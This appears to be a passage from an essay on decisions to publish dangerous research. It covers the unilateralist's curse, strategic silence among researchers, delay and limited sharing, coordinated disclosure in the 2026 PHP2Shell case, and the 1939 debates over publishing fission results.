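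With four researchers and a result worth −1, using that threshold cuts the chance of publication from 50% to 9%. But it also keeps a result worth +1 private 6% of the time, instead of almost never. Smith and Winkler's correction for over-optimistic estimates would not reduce the chance of publication by itself, because with these numbers it halves every estimate, so positive estimates stay positive.

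A researcher can defer to the group on what to do while keeping her own opinion, or, in the paper's slogan, "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest of the five publish, cuts the chance of a mistake from 58% to 16%, because only one person's error matters. A majority vote lowers it to 3%.

Existing institutions sometimes do this job. In the early 2000s, a group of journals agreed to screen papers for this kind of risk after two studies that some people thought could help weapons makers. In 1974, American microbiologists created a new procedure by agreeing to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975. Deferring to national law is less useful for research that crosses borders, because the country with the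 most favourable view of a project can allow it.

If the researchers can't hold a vote, each can imagine one and publish only if she thinks most of them would vote to publish. People tend to overestimate how many others share their views, so this works less well than a real vote, but it should restrain anyone who knows she is unusually optimistic.

It isn't obvious who should have a vote, real or imagined. Some scientists may lack the result because they thought the research was too dangerous to start, so a poll of those who have it will lean towards publication. People who would suffer from misuse also have a claim to be heard. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, point out that outsiders can't judge a secret without learning it, and telling them may amount to releasing it. A researcher can at least imagine how outsiders would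 vote if they knew the result.

### What other people's silence reveals

Work on juries provides a game-theoretic objection to the idea that altruistic researchers will fall victim to the curse. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) considered juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote makes a difference only if all the others have voted to convict, which is itself evidence of guilt. So a juror who thinks this through may vote to convict even if she privately leans towards innocence. Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed that a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent person under this rule.

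A result stays private only if everyone who has it withholds it, just as a unanimous verdict requires every juror to agree. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* applies the jury model to publication. Suppose a paper is equally likely to be good or bad for the world, and five researchers who could publish it each form an independent impression that is right 75% of the time. One of them has a favourable impression. Her decision matters only if none of the other four publishes, and if they follow their own impressions, that means all four impressions were unfavourable.

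Each favourable impression multiplies the odds that the paper is good by 0.75/0.25 = 3, and each unfavourable one divides them by 3. Starting from even odds, one favourable impression and four unfavourable ones give:

3/(3 × 3 × 3 × 3) = 1/27

Publishing then has a 1 in 28 chance (3.6%) of being good, so she should stay silent, even though her own impression is favourable and she has heard nothing from the others.

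But the other four can reason the same way. If they all decide to stay silent whatever they think, their silence is no longer evidence about the paper. A researcher with a favourable impression then has only that impression to go on, and it gives a 75% chance that the paper is good, so she should publish. But if everyone with a favourable impression would publish, silence is informative again, and the argument starts over.

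One stable answer is for the researchers to act at random some of the time. The formula in the post implies that each of the five should stay silent if her impression is unfavourable and publish with 43% probability if it is favourable. The others' silence is then just enough evidence against the paper to cancel out a favourable impression. A researcher with that impression thinks the paper is equally likely to be good or bad, so she has no reason to change her strategy.

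Randomising is better than having everyone follow their own impressions, but it is still a poor way to decide:

| How five researchers decide | Bad paper comes out | Good paper stays private | Average chance of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each follows her own impression | 76% | 0.1% | 38% |
| Each publishes 43% of the time if her impression is favourable | 43% | 14% | 29% |
| One person, chosen in advance, decides | 25% | 25% | 25% |
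| Majority vote | 10% | 10% | 10% |

With a very large group, the randomisers would still publish a bad paper about 42% of the time and suppress a good one about 19% of the time, while a majority vote would almost never be wrong.

Choosing one person to decide works better than any single strategy that all five could follow. In *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2012) proved that if identical people can't communicate, the best strategy they could all use is also a Nash equilibrium, but he notes that giving them different roles might do better. Having one decider is also stable, because if she says nothing, a colleague with a favourable impression has one impression for the paper and one against it, and so has no reason to overrule her.

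So rational researchers escape the worst of the curse, but they still do much better if they can talk. Bostrom and colleagues had already included this kind of reasoning as a way to adjust one's estimate, but they doubted that people could usually manage it. The evidence is mixed. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* put people in groups of three or six and gave each person private information. Under a unanimity rule, a large fraction voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their own information pointed to innocence. Individuals behaved much as the theory predicts, but the groups' decisions matched it less well.

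### Stakes and uncertain silence

The example assumes that publishing a bad paper is as harmful as suppressing a good one. If publishing a bad paper is more than three times as harmful, a single impression that is 75% accurate isn't enough to justify publication, and silence by all five researchers becomes stable. In the running example it is five times as harmful, because a race would do 100 units of harm and the benefit without one is 20.

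Silence can be stable and still be a mistake. All five researchers might have favourable impressions, which together would give odds of 243 to 1 that the paper is good, and each would still stay silent. If they shared their impressions, they could publish whenever at least four of the five were favourable.

The 3.6% figure also applies only if the other four have the result, have thought about it and decided against publishing. A researcher often can't tell whether a quiet colleague is being cautious or has never made the discovery. Someone without the result will be silent whether or not publishing is good, so silence is much weaker evidence when the others may not have it. If each of them has only a 50% chance of having it, the chance that publishing is good rises from 3.6% to 44%. If each has only a 40% chance, it rises to 52%, and with equal stakes she should publish.

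The others' impressions may not be independent either. If all four rely on the same expert, their unfavourable impressions may provide little more evidence than one would. If they count as only one, there is one impression on each side, and the chance that the paper is good is back to 50%.

A researcher therefore has reason to find out why others haven't published the result. *The Unilateralist's Curse, An Explanation* advises people in the minority to do this. A colleague who says "I hadn't noticed that" gives her very different evidence from one who says "we tested it and it frightened us", although neither has published anything.

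### Haven't lone dissenters often been right?

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often deal with the problem already. He gives the example of a researcher who uses a computer to search for malaria drugs and finds a promising molecule with possible side effects. He thinks she should almost certainly pass it on, even though many others are searching and she may be the most optimistic of them, because later stages of drug development exist to catch dangerous molecules. Markets likewise benefit from entrepreneurs who try ideas that most people think are worthless, even though most people are usually right about them.

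Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for very unlikely disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. Society has little experience with these, so it may have no later check to catch the mistake. Dangerous research results often belong in all three groups. Publication is also irreversible, so a researcher who publishes a dangerous result can't rely on a later check as the drug researcher can.

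Hornbein (2020) goes further in *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, arguing that people who acted alone have done a great deal of good. He names Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. He argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, from loyalty to friends to the risk of losing funding or promotion, and that a general principle of conformity would add to it. Hornbein accepts that weapons technology needs special care, but he thinks its dangers are widely understood and that altruists acting alone are at most a small part of the problem. He prefers arguments about specific harms to a general warning against acting alone.

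Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this, saying it is "not at all clear" that following their principle throughout history would have made things better. In the 2013 version of their paper, they admit that the principle could imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and they call this embarrassing. They also discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the documents presumably thought that leaking them was wrong, so an imagined vote among those people would have gone against it, though a vote that included the public might have gone the other way.

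The 2013 paper suggests that successful dissent may be easier to remember than failed dissent. If dissent really has done more good than harm, the paper offers two explanations. People may have been so deferential that the curse helped by counteracting their deference. In that case, removing the curse could do harm wherever people are still too deferential. Or humanity may have been lucky. Many separate decisions to pursue new knowledge could have amounted to one large bet on science, and the fact that it turned out well would not be a reason to make the same bet again.

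Commenters on Hornbein's post question whether the famous cases are relevant, because the model assumes that everyone wants the same thing and disagrees only about how to get it. Galileo and the Church had different values, and many of the officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had been involved in what the papers revealed. For the same reason, a researcher should give less weight to colleagues' silence if publication would embarrass those colleagues or lose them money.

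The many dissenters in history who turned out to be right are a better argument for thinking independently than for releasing dangerous information unilaterally. If Semmelweis had been wrong, doctors would have wasted some time washing their hands and could then have stopped. A method for spreading a virus can't be taken back once it is published, and it may do far more damage than any single good paper can make up for.

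One commenter advises people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally". A majority is useful evidence only if its members have thought for themselves. If nine out of ten people repeat what one respected figure says, the majority reflects only that person's opinion. A group that wants to benefit from voting therefore has to let its members disagree in public, as long as they can do so without revealing the secret.

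### "Someone else will publish it anyway"

The curse makes a researcher more cautious when many other people have her result. The same fact can also seem to make caution pointless. If nine others have the result and each will publish with an independent probability of 0.3, the chance that at least one of them does is:

1 − 0.7⁹ = 0.96

Her decision matters only in the other 4% of cases, so *m* is 0.04. With a race probability *r* of 0.3, publishing in the running example is worth 1 − 16*m*, or 0.36, so she should publish. At *m* = 1, publishing the same paper would be worth −15.

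Suppose all ten researchers reason this way and publish. The result is then certain to come out, with an expected loss of 16. Each researcher's calculation about her own paper was sound, but even if each paper brings its separate benefit of 1, the total is 10 − 16 = −6. If all ten had withheld the result, the total would have been 0.

Marginal reasoning worked for the earlier series of releases because each release was measured against the ones before it. The first of these ten papers would fail that test, with *m* = 1. But here the researchers decide at the same time, and each treats the other nine papers as if they were already published.

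Publishing is worth +1 to a researcher if everyone else publishes, because the result is out anyway, and −15 if everyone else holds back. So she wants to hold back when the others do, whereas she would be tempted to publish if she cared only about her own career. Everyone publishing and everyone holding back are both stable outcomes, and which one the researchers reach depends on what they expect of each other. In the example, the 30% chance of publishing that she gives each of the others is close to the tipping point. At 25%, *m* would be 0.075, publishing would be worth −0.2, and she should hold back.

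The two arguments also interact in the formula. Her decision matters only if all nine others stay silent, so *r* should be the chance of a race in that case. Suppose she estimates *r* at 0.1 from her own analysis. With *m* = 0.04, publishing seems to be worth 1 + 0.04 × 8 = 1.3. But if nine informed people all held back, they might know something about the danger that she doesn't. If their silence would raise her estimate of *r* to 0.5, publishing is worth 1 + 0.04 × (20 − 60) = −0.6. So if she uses a small *m* to account for the others, she also has to adjust *r* for what she would infer from their silence.

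### Choosing an act or choosing a rule

Shevlane and Dafoe think a researcher should set aside the chance that another scientist would publish and instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" She should still consider whether attackers would make the discovery themselves, since no rule for scientists will stop them. In the example, if no attacker would find the result, she sets *m* to 1 and withholds the paper.

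This fits rule consequentialism, the view that an act is right if it follows the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. If she judged each act separately, she would consider only what her own paper changes.

Shevlane and Dafoe's advice prevents researchers from releasing a result because they predict attackers will get it anyway, and so making the prediction true. They describe two master's students at Brown University who rebuilt GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had only partly released. The students released their version to show that a malicious person could easily do the same, but this made it available to people who couldn't have rebuilt the model themselves. A scientist's ability to copy a result is poor evidence that attackers would have had it without her help.

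Shevlane and Dafoe also exclude the argument that a paper adds little to work already in print. That seems too strong, because a rule adopted today cannot withdraw papers that are already published.

The main objection to following the ideal rule is that other people may not follow it. If the other nine are certain to publish, a researcher who holds back gives up a benefit of 1 without preventing any harm. She may also lose the chance to publish first with a warning or a defence attached. The world would be better if everyone held back, but that would be an odd reason to call holding back the better choice for her when the others will publish anyway.

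But she doesn't need everyone to follow the rule. Suppose some of the nine have promised to hold back and will keep their word, while the rest each still have a 30% chance of publishing:

| Others who will hold back | *m* | Value of publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | +0.4 |
| 2 | 0.08 | −0.3 |
| 5 | 0.24 | −2.8 |
| 9 | 1 | −15 |

Two reliable promises are enough to change her decision, and her own promise then makes it easier for the next person to join. Physicists tried to organise a similar agreement in 1939. But one person who is certain to publish brings *m* back to 0, however many others have promised. She should therefore spend more time finding out who is most likely to refuse than counting supporters.

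Whether a researcher should evaluate her own act or a rule for everyone in her position depends mainly on whether the others' decisions are still open. If a rival's paper is already in press, or a foreign government will release the result for reasons of its own, she should treat that as a fact and calculate what her own paper adds. Measured rates of rediscovery can help her estimate how much time withholding it would gain.

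If the others are colleagues who are still deciding and have much the same evidence and aims, the 30% figure refers to people who may be waiting to see what she does. She should then ask what all ten ought to do, and try to get them to agree to it. The case for a rule is even stronger for a journal editor or the head of a large laboratory, because their decisions will apply to many papers and set an example for other institutions.

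The hardest case is a researcher who can't contact the others and doesn't know how they think. Armstrong's identical people all choose the same strategy, so each is in effect choosing for the group. Real researchers are only partly alike, but the researcher can still estimate how many of the others would withhold the result for the reasons that persuade her, and use the table to see whether that is enough to make withholding the better choice. If she expects at most one of them to withhold it, publishing is still slightly better. If she expects at least two to withhold it and nobody is certain to publish, withholding is better, even without an agreement.

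## Choosing between delay, redaction and limited sharing

In the running example, a researcher who puts *r* at 0.2 and *m* at 0.3 should stay silent if her only alternative is to publish everything. Publishing is worth −0.2 and silence is worth 0. But she could also publish later, leave out the method, or show the result only to people she has checked. For each option, she needs to know how much of the benefit it keeps, how much of the harm it prevents, how likely the withheld information is to leak, and what people will learn from knowing that she is withholding something.

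### Putting partial options into the formula

Suppose an option keeps a share *u* of the benefit *b*, lets through a share *v* of the race harm *c*, and keeps a share *w* of the fixed benefit *k*. If nothing leaks, it is worth:

*wk* + *m*[(1 − *r*)*ub* − *rvc*]

Some invented shares show how the options might compare:

| Option | Benefit kept (*u*) | Harm let through (*v*) | Fixed benefit kept (*w*) | Value |
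|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything now | 100% | 100% | 100% | −0.2 |
| Publish without the method | 50% | 40% | 100% | 1.0 |
| Publish everything in a year | 80% | 60% | 100% | 1.24 |
| Share with a few people | 60% | 20% | 50% | 2.18 |
| Stay silent | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Limited sharing gives up two-fifths of the benefit but prevents four-fifths of the harm. The calculation is 0.5 + 0.3(0.8 × 12 − 0.2 × 20) = 2.18.

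Limited sharing isn't always the best option. In Douglas's story about cheap therapeutic viruses, most of the benefit depends on hospitals worldwide using the method. If sharing it with a few laboratories kept only 5% of the benefit but allowed 20% of the harm, it would be worth −0.46, less than silence.

A compromise can be worse than either publishing everything or publishing nothing. If the danger lies in the idea itself, leaving out the method might halve the benefit but still allow 90% of the harm. The redacted paper would then be worth 1 + 0.3(8 − 18) = −2, which is worse than publishing in full, and withholding the result would be the best of the three.

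She needs only a rough estimate of *r* to choose. Given the shares in the table, and leaving aside redaction and delay, she should publish everything if *r* is below about 11%, share the result with a few people if it is between about 11% and 43%, and stay silent if it is higher.

A researcher can also combine these options or move from one to another. Microsoft's protein-design team combined a delay with controlled access, and OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages.

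### If the secret gets out

Limited sharing is worth 2.18 only if the people who receive the result keep it to themselves. Suppose a leak has the same good and bad effects as full publication, except that the researcher still gets only half of *k*, because her students never write a proper paper. The leak is then worth 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7. If *q* is the chance of a leak, limited sharing is better than silence as long as:

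(1 − *q*) × 2.18 − *q* × 0.7 > 0

This holds until *q* reaches about 76%. If a leak would let her publish the paper after all and recover the rest of *k*, the limit rises to about 92%.

Both limits are probably too high, because a leak may spread the harm more than the benefit. Attackers can use a stolen file at once, but a hospital or software company may not trust an anonymous one. If a leak causes all of the harm but only 60% of the benefit, its value is 0.5 + 0.3(9.6 − 20) = −2.62, and the limit falls to about 45%.

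The chance of a leak grows with the number of people who know the result. If each person has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 10% with ten people, 45% with 60, and 63% with 100. The added risk from telling an eleventh person lowers expected value by about 0.04 units, so the researcher should tell that person only if they would contribute more than that.

The comparison also assumes that a result the researcher withholds cannot leak. If a thief could take it from her own computer, she should count only the risk that sharing adds.

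A secret can do harm without leaking if people know that it exists. In the earlier discussion, a race caused a loss of 100 units in addition to the harm from the result itself. If news of a restricted paper raised the chance of such a race from 20% to 22%, that would cancel the whole 2.18. Rivals may also look for the result themselves, as may have happened after Google announced its quantum attack without publishing the method.

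### How long should the maker of a program get?

Coordinated disclosure, a standard practice for reporting software flaws, combines delay with limited sharing. The finder reports the flaw privately to the program's maker, and they agree on a date to make it public. Before then, the maker writes a fix and may share it with companies that distribute the program. The maker releases the fix on the day the flaw becomes public.

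They also need to agree on what happens if the fix isn't ready. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a public-spirited planner who decides how long to protect the maker from disclosure. The maker then decides when to release a fix. Left alone, the maker typically takes longer than is best for society, so the planner can improve the outcome by shortening the protected period.

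A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that fixing a flaw in *t* weeks costs the maker 400/*t*, because hurrying is expensive, and that users lose 4 units for every week they go without the fix, because attackers may find the flaw on their own. The total cost is:

400/*t* + 4*t*

The total cost of waiting *t* weeks is 400/*t* + 4*t*, which is lowest at 10 weeks, when it comes to 80. But suppose the maker bears only a quarter of its users' losses, perhaps through lost sales. Its own cost is then 400/*t* + *t*, which is lowest at 20 weeks. Waiting that long raises the total cost to 100.

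Suppose the finder will publish the flaw after 10 weeks whether or not there is a fix, and that users would then lose 40 units a week until they got one. A quarter of that loss is enough to make further delay unattractive to the maker, so it finishes the fix in exactly 10 weeks and the finder never has to publish an unfixed flaw.

A deadline that is too short can be worse than none. If the finder allows only 2 weeks, the maker loses less by missing the deadline and finishing after about 6.3 weeks. Users are then exposed to a published flaw for more than four weeks, and the total loss is about 244. A finder who wants to pressure the maker therefore needs to know roughly how long the work takes.

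Arora and colleagues also let the maker choose how good the fix is, and found that a longer protected period doesn't always lead to a better fix.

The same reasoning applies outside software if the researcher can name somebody who will use the delay to build a defence. If no such person exists, a deadline puts pressure on nobody, and she needs another reason to think the result will be safer to publish later.

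### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The programming language PHP runs on some 70% of websites, according to *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026). In October 2026, its maintainers fixed two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that under the right conditions let a stranger run code on a website's server. They had planned a coordinated disclosure, but news of the flaws got out two days early.

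According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the security firm Calif reported a working attack on 11 August. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault on the same day. When two teams report a fault on one day, others are probably close behind, so nobody could expect silence to last for years. (The two weren't entirely separate, since Calif was auditing PHP as part of an OpenAI programme.)

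Daubois (2026) writes in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* that the eventual fix was submitted for review on 25 September and reached its final version on 18 October. The release was due on 22 October. Krazit (2026) explains in *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled* that the companies involved wanted the fix and the news to come out at the same time because AI models can now turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack very quickly.

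On 20 October, the flaws' identification numbers began to circulate online. An anonymous forum post appeared and then vanished, and a security company publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) quotes Clint Gibler of OpenAI as saying that people everywhere immediately began hunting for the flaws and trying to build attacks. PHP's maintainers brought the release forward to 21 October. Calif accidentally published a video of the attack, and copies spread after the firm deleted it.

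Governments and companies took hundreds of websites offline as a precaution (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). Arghire (2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*) dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October, before the public leak, and the start of mass activity to shortly after the release. Even so, Whittaker concluded that a wave of mass hacking had largely been averted.

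The secret was kept for 70 of the planned 72 days and leaked after the fix was finished. A leak on 20 September would have been much worse, because the fix wasn't ready then. A single figure for the chance of a leak doesn't show this difference. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a leak before the fix is ready, which would cause 100 units of harm, and a 60% chance of a leak in the last two days, which would cause 5. The expected harm is 5 units from the early leak and only 3 from the late one. It therefore makes sense to tell very few people until the fix is ready, and to accept a higher risk of leaks once distributors need to prepare.

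### The distributor that went first

One distributor, Chainguard, released its fixed version of PHP more than six hours before everyone else. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) describes both sides of the dispute. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said other security companies had confirmed attacks, a lot was already public, and the flaw was very easy to find. Nils Adermann of the PHP Foundation replied that people had been probing for the flaw but there were no confirmed attacks. They also disagree about whether Chainguard told the PHP team.

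The early release protected anyone who installed Chainguard's public version. But it also let attackers study the fix and work out the flaw while most PHP users were still waiting for a fix. Barnes thinks it was a bad decision, because the official release was only hours away and other distributors were still preparing. I think Barnes is right, unless attackers already had a working method, in which case the fix would have revealed little to them.

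Close to 100 companies were keeping the secret, according to Adermann, and any of them could have made this decision alone. The unilateralist's curse applies here too, because even if each company had only a 1% chance of judging that the time had come, there was a 63% chance that at least one would.

In their advance notice, quoted by Redmond (2026) in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*, PHP's maintainers reserved the right to release early if details became public or if there was evidence of active attacks. That is better than a fixed date with no exceptions, but the dispute with Chainguard was partly about what counts as evidence. A group that shares a secret should agree in advance whether failed attacks are enough to end the secrecy, and who decides.

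Lorenc's account also suggests that the name of the affected program can be enough of a clue to find a flaw. On 16 October, one of the original researchers told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. That night, before getting any details, the company found the flaw using its own tools and an AI model with a basic prompt. An attacker who heard the same rumour might have done the same, and redacting the technical details could not have prevented it.

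The October fix was incomplete. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that PHP had to repair it in November. The final version of the October fix was ready two days before the leak, so the leak doesn't explain the mistake. The planned deadline may have rushed the work, or the problem may simply have been hard.

### Who should decide?

A researcher who chooses alone between delay, redaction and limited sharing will make mistakes that other people could catch. Selgelid (2007), in *A tale of two studies*, argues that some research should not be published, but that scientists aren't in a position to know which, and that governments alone can't be trusted to balance the competing interests. A virologist usually doesn't know which groups are trying to make weapons, and an official who does know may have little idea what other virologists could do with the paper.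 Each also has a personal stake in the decision, since scientists gain from publishing and security officials are more likely to be blamed for an attack than for a missing vaccine.

Many university ethics boards can't bring the two together. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* cite earlier work showing that boards may decline questions about disclosing software flaws, because their job is to protect people who take part in studies. Other boards lack the expertise. In one notorious case, researchers tested whether they could slip flaws into Linux, a widely used operating system, without telling its developers. Their board decided the study didn't involve human subjects.

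Sri Ramulu and colleagues also reviewed all 1,154 papers from the four leading computer security conferences of 2024. Authors who discussed ethics mostly reported board approval, protection of participants and responsible disclosure, such as warning the software's maker. They said little about how they had balanced harms against benefits, so a newcomer can learn little from these papers about why a team thought publication was worthwhile.

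*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a committee for each decision to withhold information. It would have at least three members: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert in the subject. For claims that people will use to justify releasing an AI system, Navaie wants a standing body with recorded minutes. The proposal is for AI safety research, but nothing in its structure is specific to AI. In 1940, American physicists set up a committee to review papers on fission.

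The committee would also need a voting rule. A majority vote prevents its most optimistic or most pessimistic member from deciding alone.

### What should they write down?

Navaie would have the committee complete and sign a record with five parts, and would treat a missing part as a reason to refuse the restriction. For the running example, the record might look like this:

| Part of the record | Possible entry |
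|---|---|
| Who could misuse the result, how, and on what scale | Rivals in a race could use it before testing it properly |
| How plausible and how large the harm is | A 20% chance of a race, in which the result would do 100 units of harm |
| Whether redaction or controlled access would help | Redaction would prevent 60% of the harm, and controlled access 80% |
| The level of disclosure chosen | Controlled access for a few named laboratories |
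| A date or condition for reconsidering | In twelve months, or sooner if somebody else publishes the method |

A result can be published in full, published with redactions, shared under controlled access or released after a delay. Navaie compares these options to the practice of drug companies, which publish trial plans and side-effect data but not how they make the drug. Outsiders can then check whether the evidence supports a claim without learning how to copy the product.

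A public log would list the committee's members, the level of disclosure, the review date and the kinds of material withheld. Anyone could challenge the restriction, and a committee with at least half its members new to the case would reconsider it.

The record has no entry for the benefit people lose because of the restriction. A committee could complete all five parts honestly and still withhold a paper that would do far more good than harm. Naming the members may make this more likely, since they will expect more blame for a disaster than for a treatment that never reached anyone. A sixth entry estimating the lost benefit would let a critic redo the comparison of benefit and harm.

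Navaie says that publishing the fact that a restriction exists, and the basic reason for it, lets others check the decision without defeating the restriction. That is reasonable when the danger lies in the details, but Chainguard's experience suggests that it can fail when a hint is enough to help people find what is being withheld. If PHP's maintainers had announced in August that they were withholding a serious flaw, people would have started looking for it weeks before a fix was ready. In such a case, the committee could seal its record and publish it once the danger has passed. An outside body should hold a copy so that the committee can't quietly rewrite or lose it.

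### Restrictions that never end

A temporary restriction is flawed if nobody can say what would end it. The people who imposed it may leave, and their successors will find it easier to keep it in place than to take responsibility for lifting it. Meanwhile, the reasons for it may disappear. Suppose the chance of a race in the running example falls from 20% to 5%. Limited sharing is then worth 3.62 units and full publication is worth 5.2, so keeping the restriction wastes 1.58 units.

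The review needs a date as well as a condition. "When defences are ready" is a sensible condition, but if nobody is building the defences and nobody has to check by a set date, the restriction will last indefinitely without anyone having chosen that. If the committee wants to extend the restriction past the date, it should have to complete the record again, including why the last period wasn't long enough. Otherwise it can just change the date each year.

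Without a deadline, a fix can stall, as one did at PHP. In 2024, a developer working for the PHP Foundation found the first signs of one of the October flaws while fixing a problem from an outside audit. Nobody then knew how to turn it into an attack, and every proposed fix had drawbacks, such as breaking existing software. The security team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree on which drawbacks to accept, so work stalled and restarted over many months. The PHP Foundation called the delay "a structural failure" and said the team was changing its processes so that a majority could decide. By the time Calif and OpenAI reported the flaw in August 2026, the team had known about the underlying problem for well over a year.

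## Past decisions set against the method: fission, influenza and GPT-2

In 1939 and 1940, a few physicists had to decide whether to publish results that suggested an atomic bomb might be possible. They argued about how likely the danger was, whether rivals already had the results, and whether anyone would keep a promise not to publish. Their letters and recollections survive, so we can compare what they believed with what was true.

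### Fermi's ten per cent

When a uranium nucleus splits (fission), it may release neutrons that split other nuclei. If it releases enough, the process sustains itself as a chain reaction, which can run a power station if it is slow or destroy a city if it is fast.

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began thinking about chain reactions in 1933, before anyone knew that uranium could split. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, describes how Szilard patented his ideas and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. British physicists were cool towards him. They thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, which was true of the mechanisms he was then considering, and they suspected he wanted the patent for the money.

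Szilard heard about fission in January 1939, after moving to New York. He asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, to urge Enrico Fermi, Columbia's leading nuclear physicist, to maintain secrecy. Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" As Szilard remembered it, he and Rabi then went to ask Fermi why, and Fermi said there was only a remote possibility of a chain reaction. When Rabi asked what he meant by remote, Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent isn't remote if "we may die of it".

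Nobody in the room disputed the number. Szilard thought he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming it would happen and taking precautions.

Rabi was right to bring up the stakes, but the decision also depended on how likely publication was to cause a disaster. Ten per cent was only the chance that a chain reaction was possible. For publication to cause a disaster, Germany would also have to build a bomb that it wouldn't have built otherwise. Suppose the chance of that was 2% if a chain reaction was possible. The chance of disaster from publishing would then be 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.2%, and silence would be worthwhile if a German bomb were more than 500 times as bad as delaying some physics papers, which most people would accept. A better argument for Fermi would have been that silence couldn't work,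 which would make the 2% much smaller.

### Szilard's pact

On 2 February 1939, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a strong group in Paris. Szilard said that physicists in New York were worried about bombs and might want to restrict publication, and that he would cable if they agreed on anything. Two days later, Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was working on fission, as he supposed every nuclear physics laboratory was, but didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

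The French team believed *m* was close to zero because they thought scientists everywhere were hard at work on the question. According to Weart, only one other group, at Columbia, was then doing a similar experiment. Few laboratories had the ingenuity, the powerful radioactive source and the interest in chain reactions that the experiment needed. So the only rival that could have beaten the French was at Columbia, where Szilard was pressing for silence.

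The Columbia physicists found the neutrons independently. They estimated about two per fission, which made a chain reaction look barely possible, and sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Three days later, Szilard and another Hungarian physicist, Edward Teller, urged Fermi to keep the work secret. Fermi thought this was wrong but said he would abide by the majority, and he arranged for the journal to hold the papers. His decision is a good example of Bostrom and colleagues' principle of conformity.

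Then the French note arrived, and Fermi decided there was no secret left to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the crucial quantity, the number of neutrons per fission. He also thought that if Columbia stayed silent, Joliot would have to stop publishing too, because otherwise Columbia could read his results without sharing its own. They left the decision to George Pegram, who headed the physics department.

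While Pegram deliberated, Szilard and his friends tried to organise other physicists. On 31 March, Victor Weisskopf cabled Halban with a plan. Authors would send their papers to journals as usual to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised their support and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. A team at the Carnegie Institution in Washington agreed to withhold its future papers. Niels Bohr doubted both that fission could make a devastating explosion and that physicists could keep important results from military experts, but he went along with the plan.

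The French discussed the proposal at length and rejected it. They expected nuclear power long before nuclear weapons, and Weart thinks they were right about the kind of bomb people then imagined, which would have needed tons of natural uranium. They feared losing the credit, and with it the money to develop nuclear power. They could hardly believe that everyone would keep an unprecedented agreement proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. They might have taken it more seriously from Fermi or Bohr. They also thought that papers circulating privately in four countries would probably reach Germany anyway.

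A mistake in the press also influenced the French team. An American news service had reported on 24 February that the Carnegie team had seen neutrons from uranium, and in March it described the French discovery as a confirmation of that work. But the Carnegie neutrons came out some seconds after fission and were too few to sustain a chain reaction. The French cabled that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late. Szilard explained the mistake the next day, and Joliot replied that he favored publishing.

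Pegram then decided to publish too. Szilard later learned of another misunderstanding behind that decision. He had told Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, about Columbia's results, and Goldhaber had promised to keep quiet. When Rabi discovered that Goldhaber knew, he wrongly concluded that the secret was already out.

### What the April paper set off

On 22 April 1939, *Nature* published the French estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government and start experiments. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Weart thinks the French work may also have prompted Soviet physicists to write to their Academy of Sciences, but is less sure of this.

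The paper therefore did its main damage through *r*. Nobody could build a reactor from a neutron count, but the count gave scientists a reason to approach their governments. A published error can also start a race. The paper's count was too high (the true figure is about 2.5), and a reader who had seen only Columbia's estimate of two would have had less reason for alarm.

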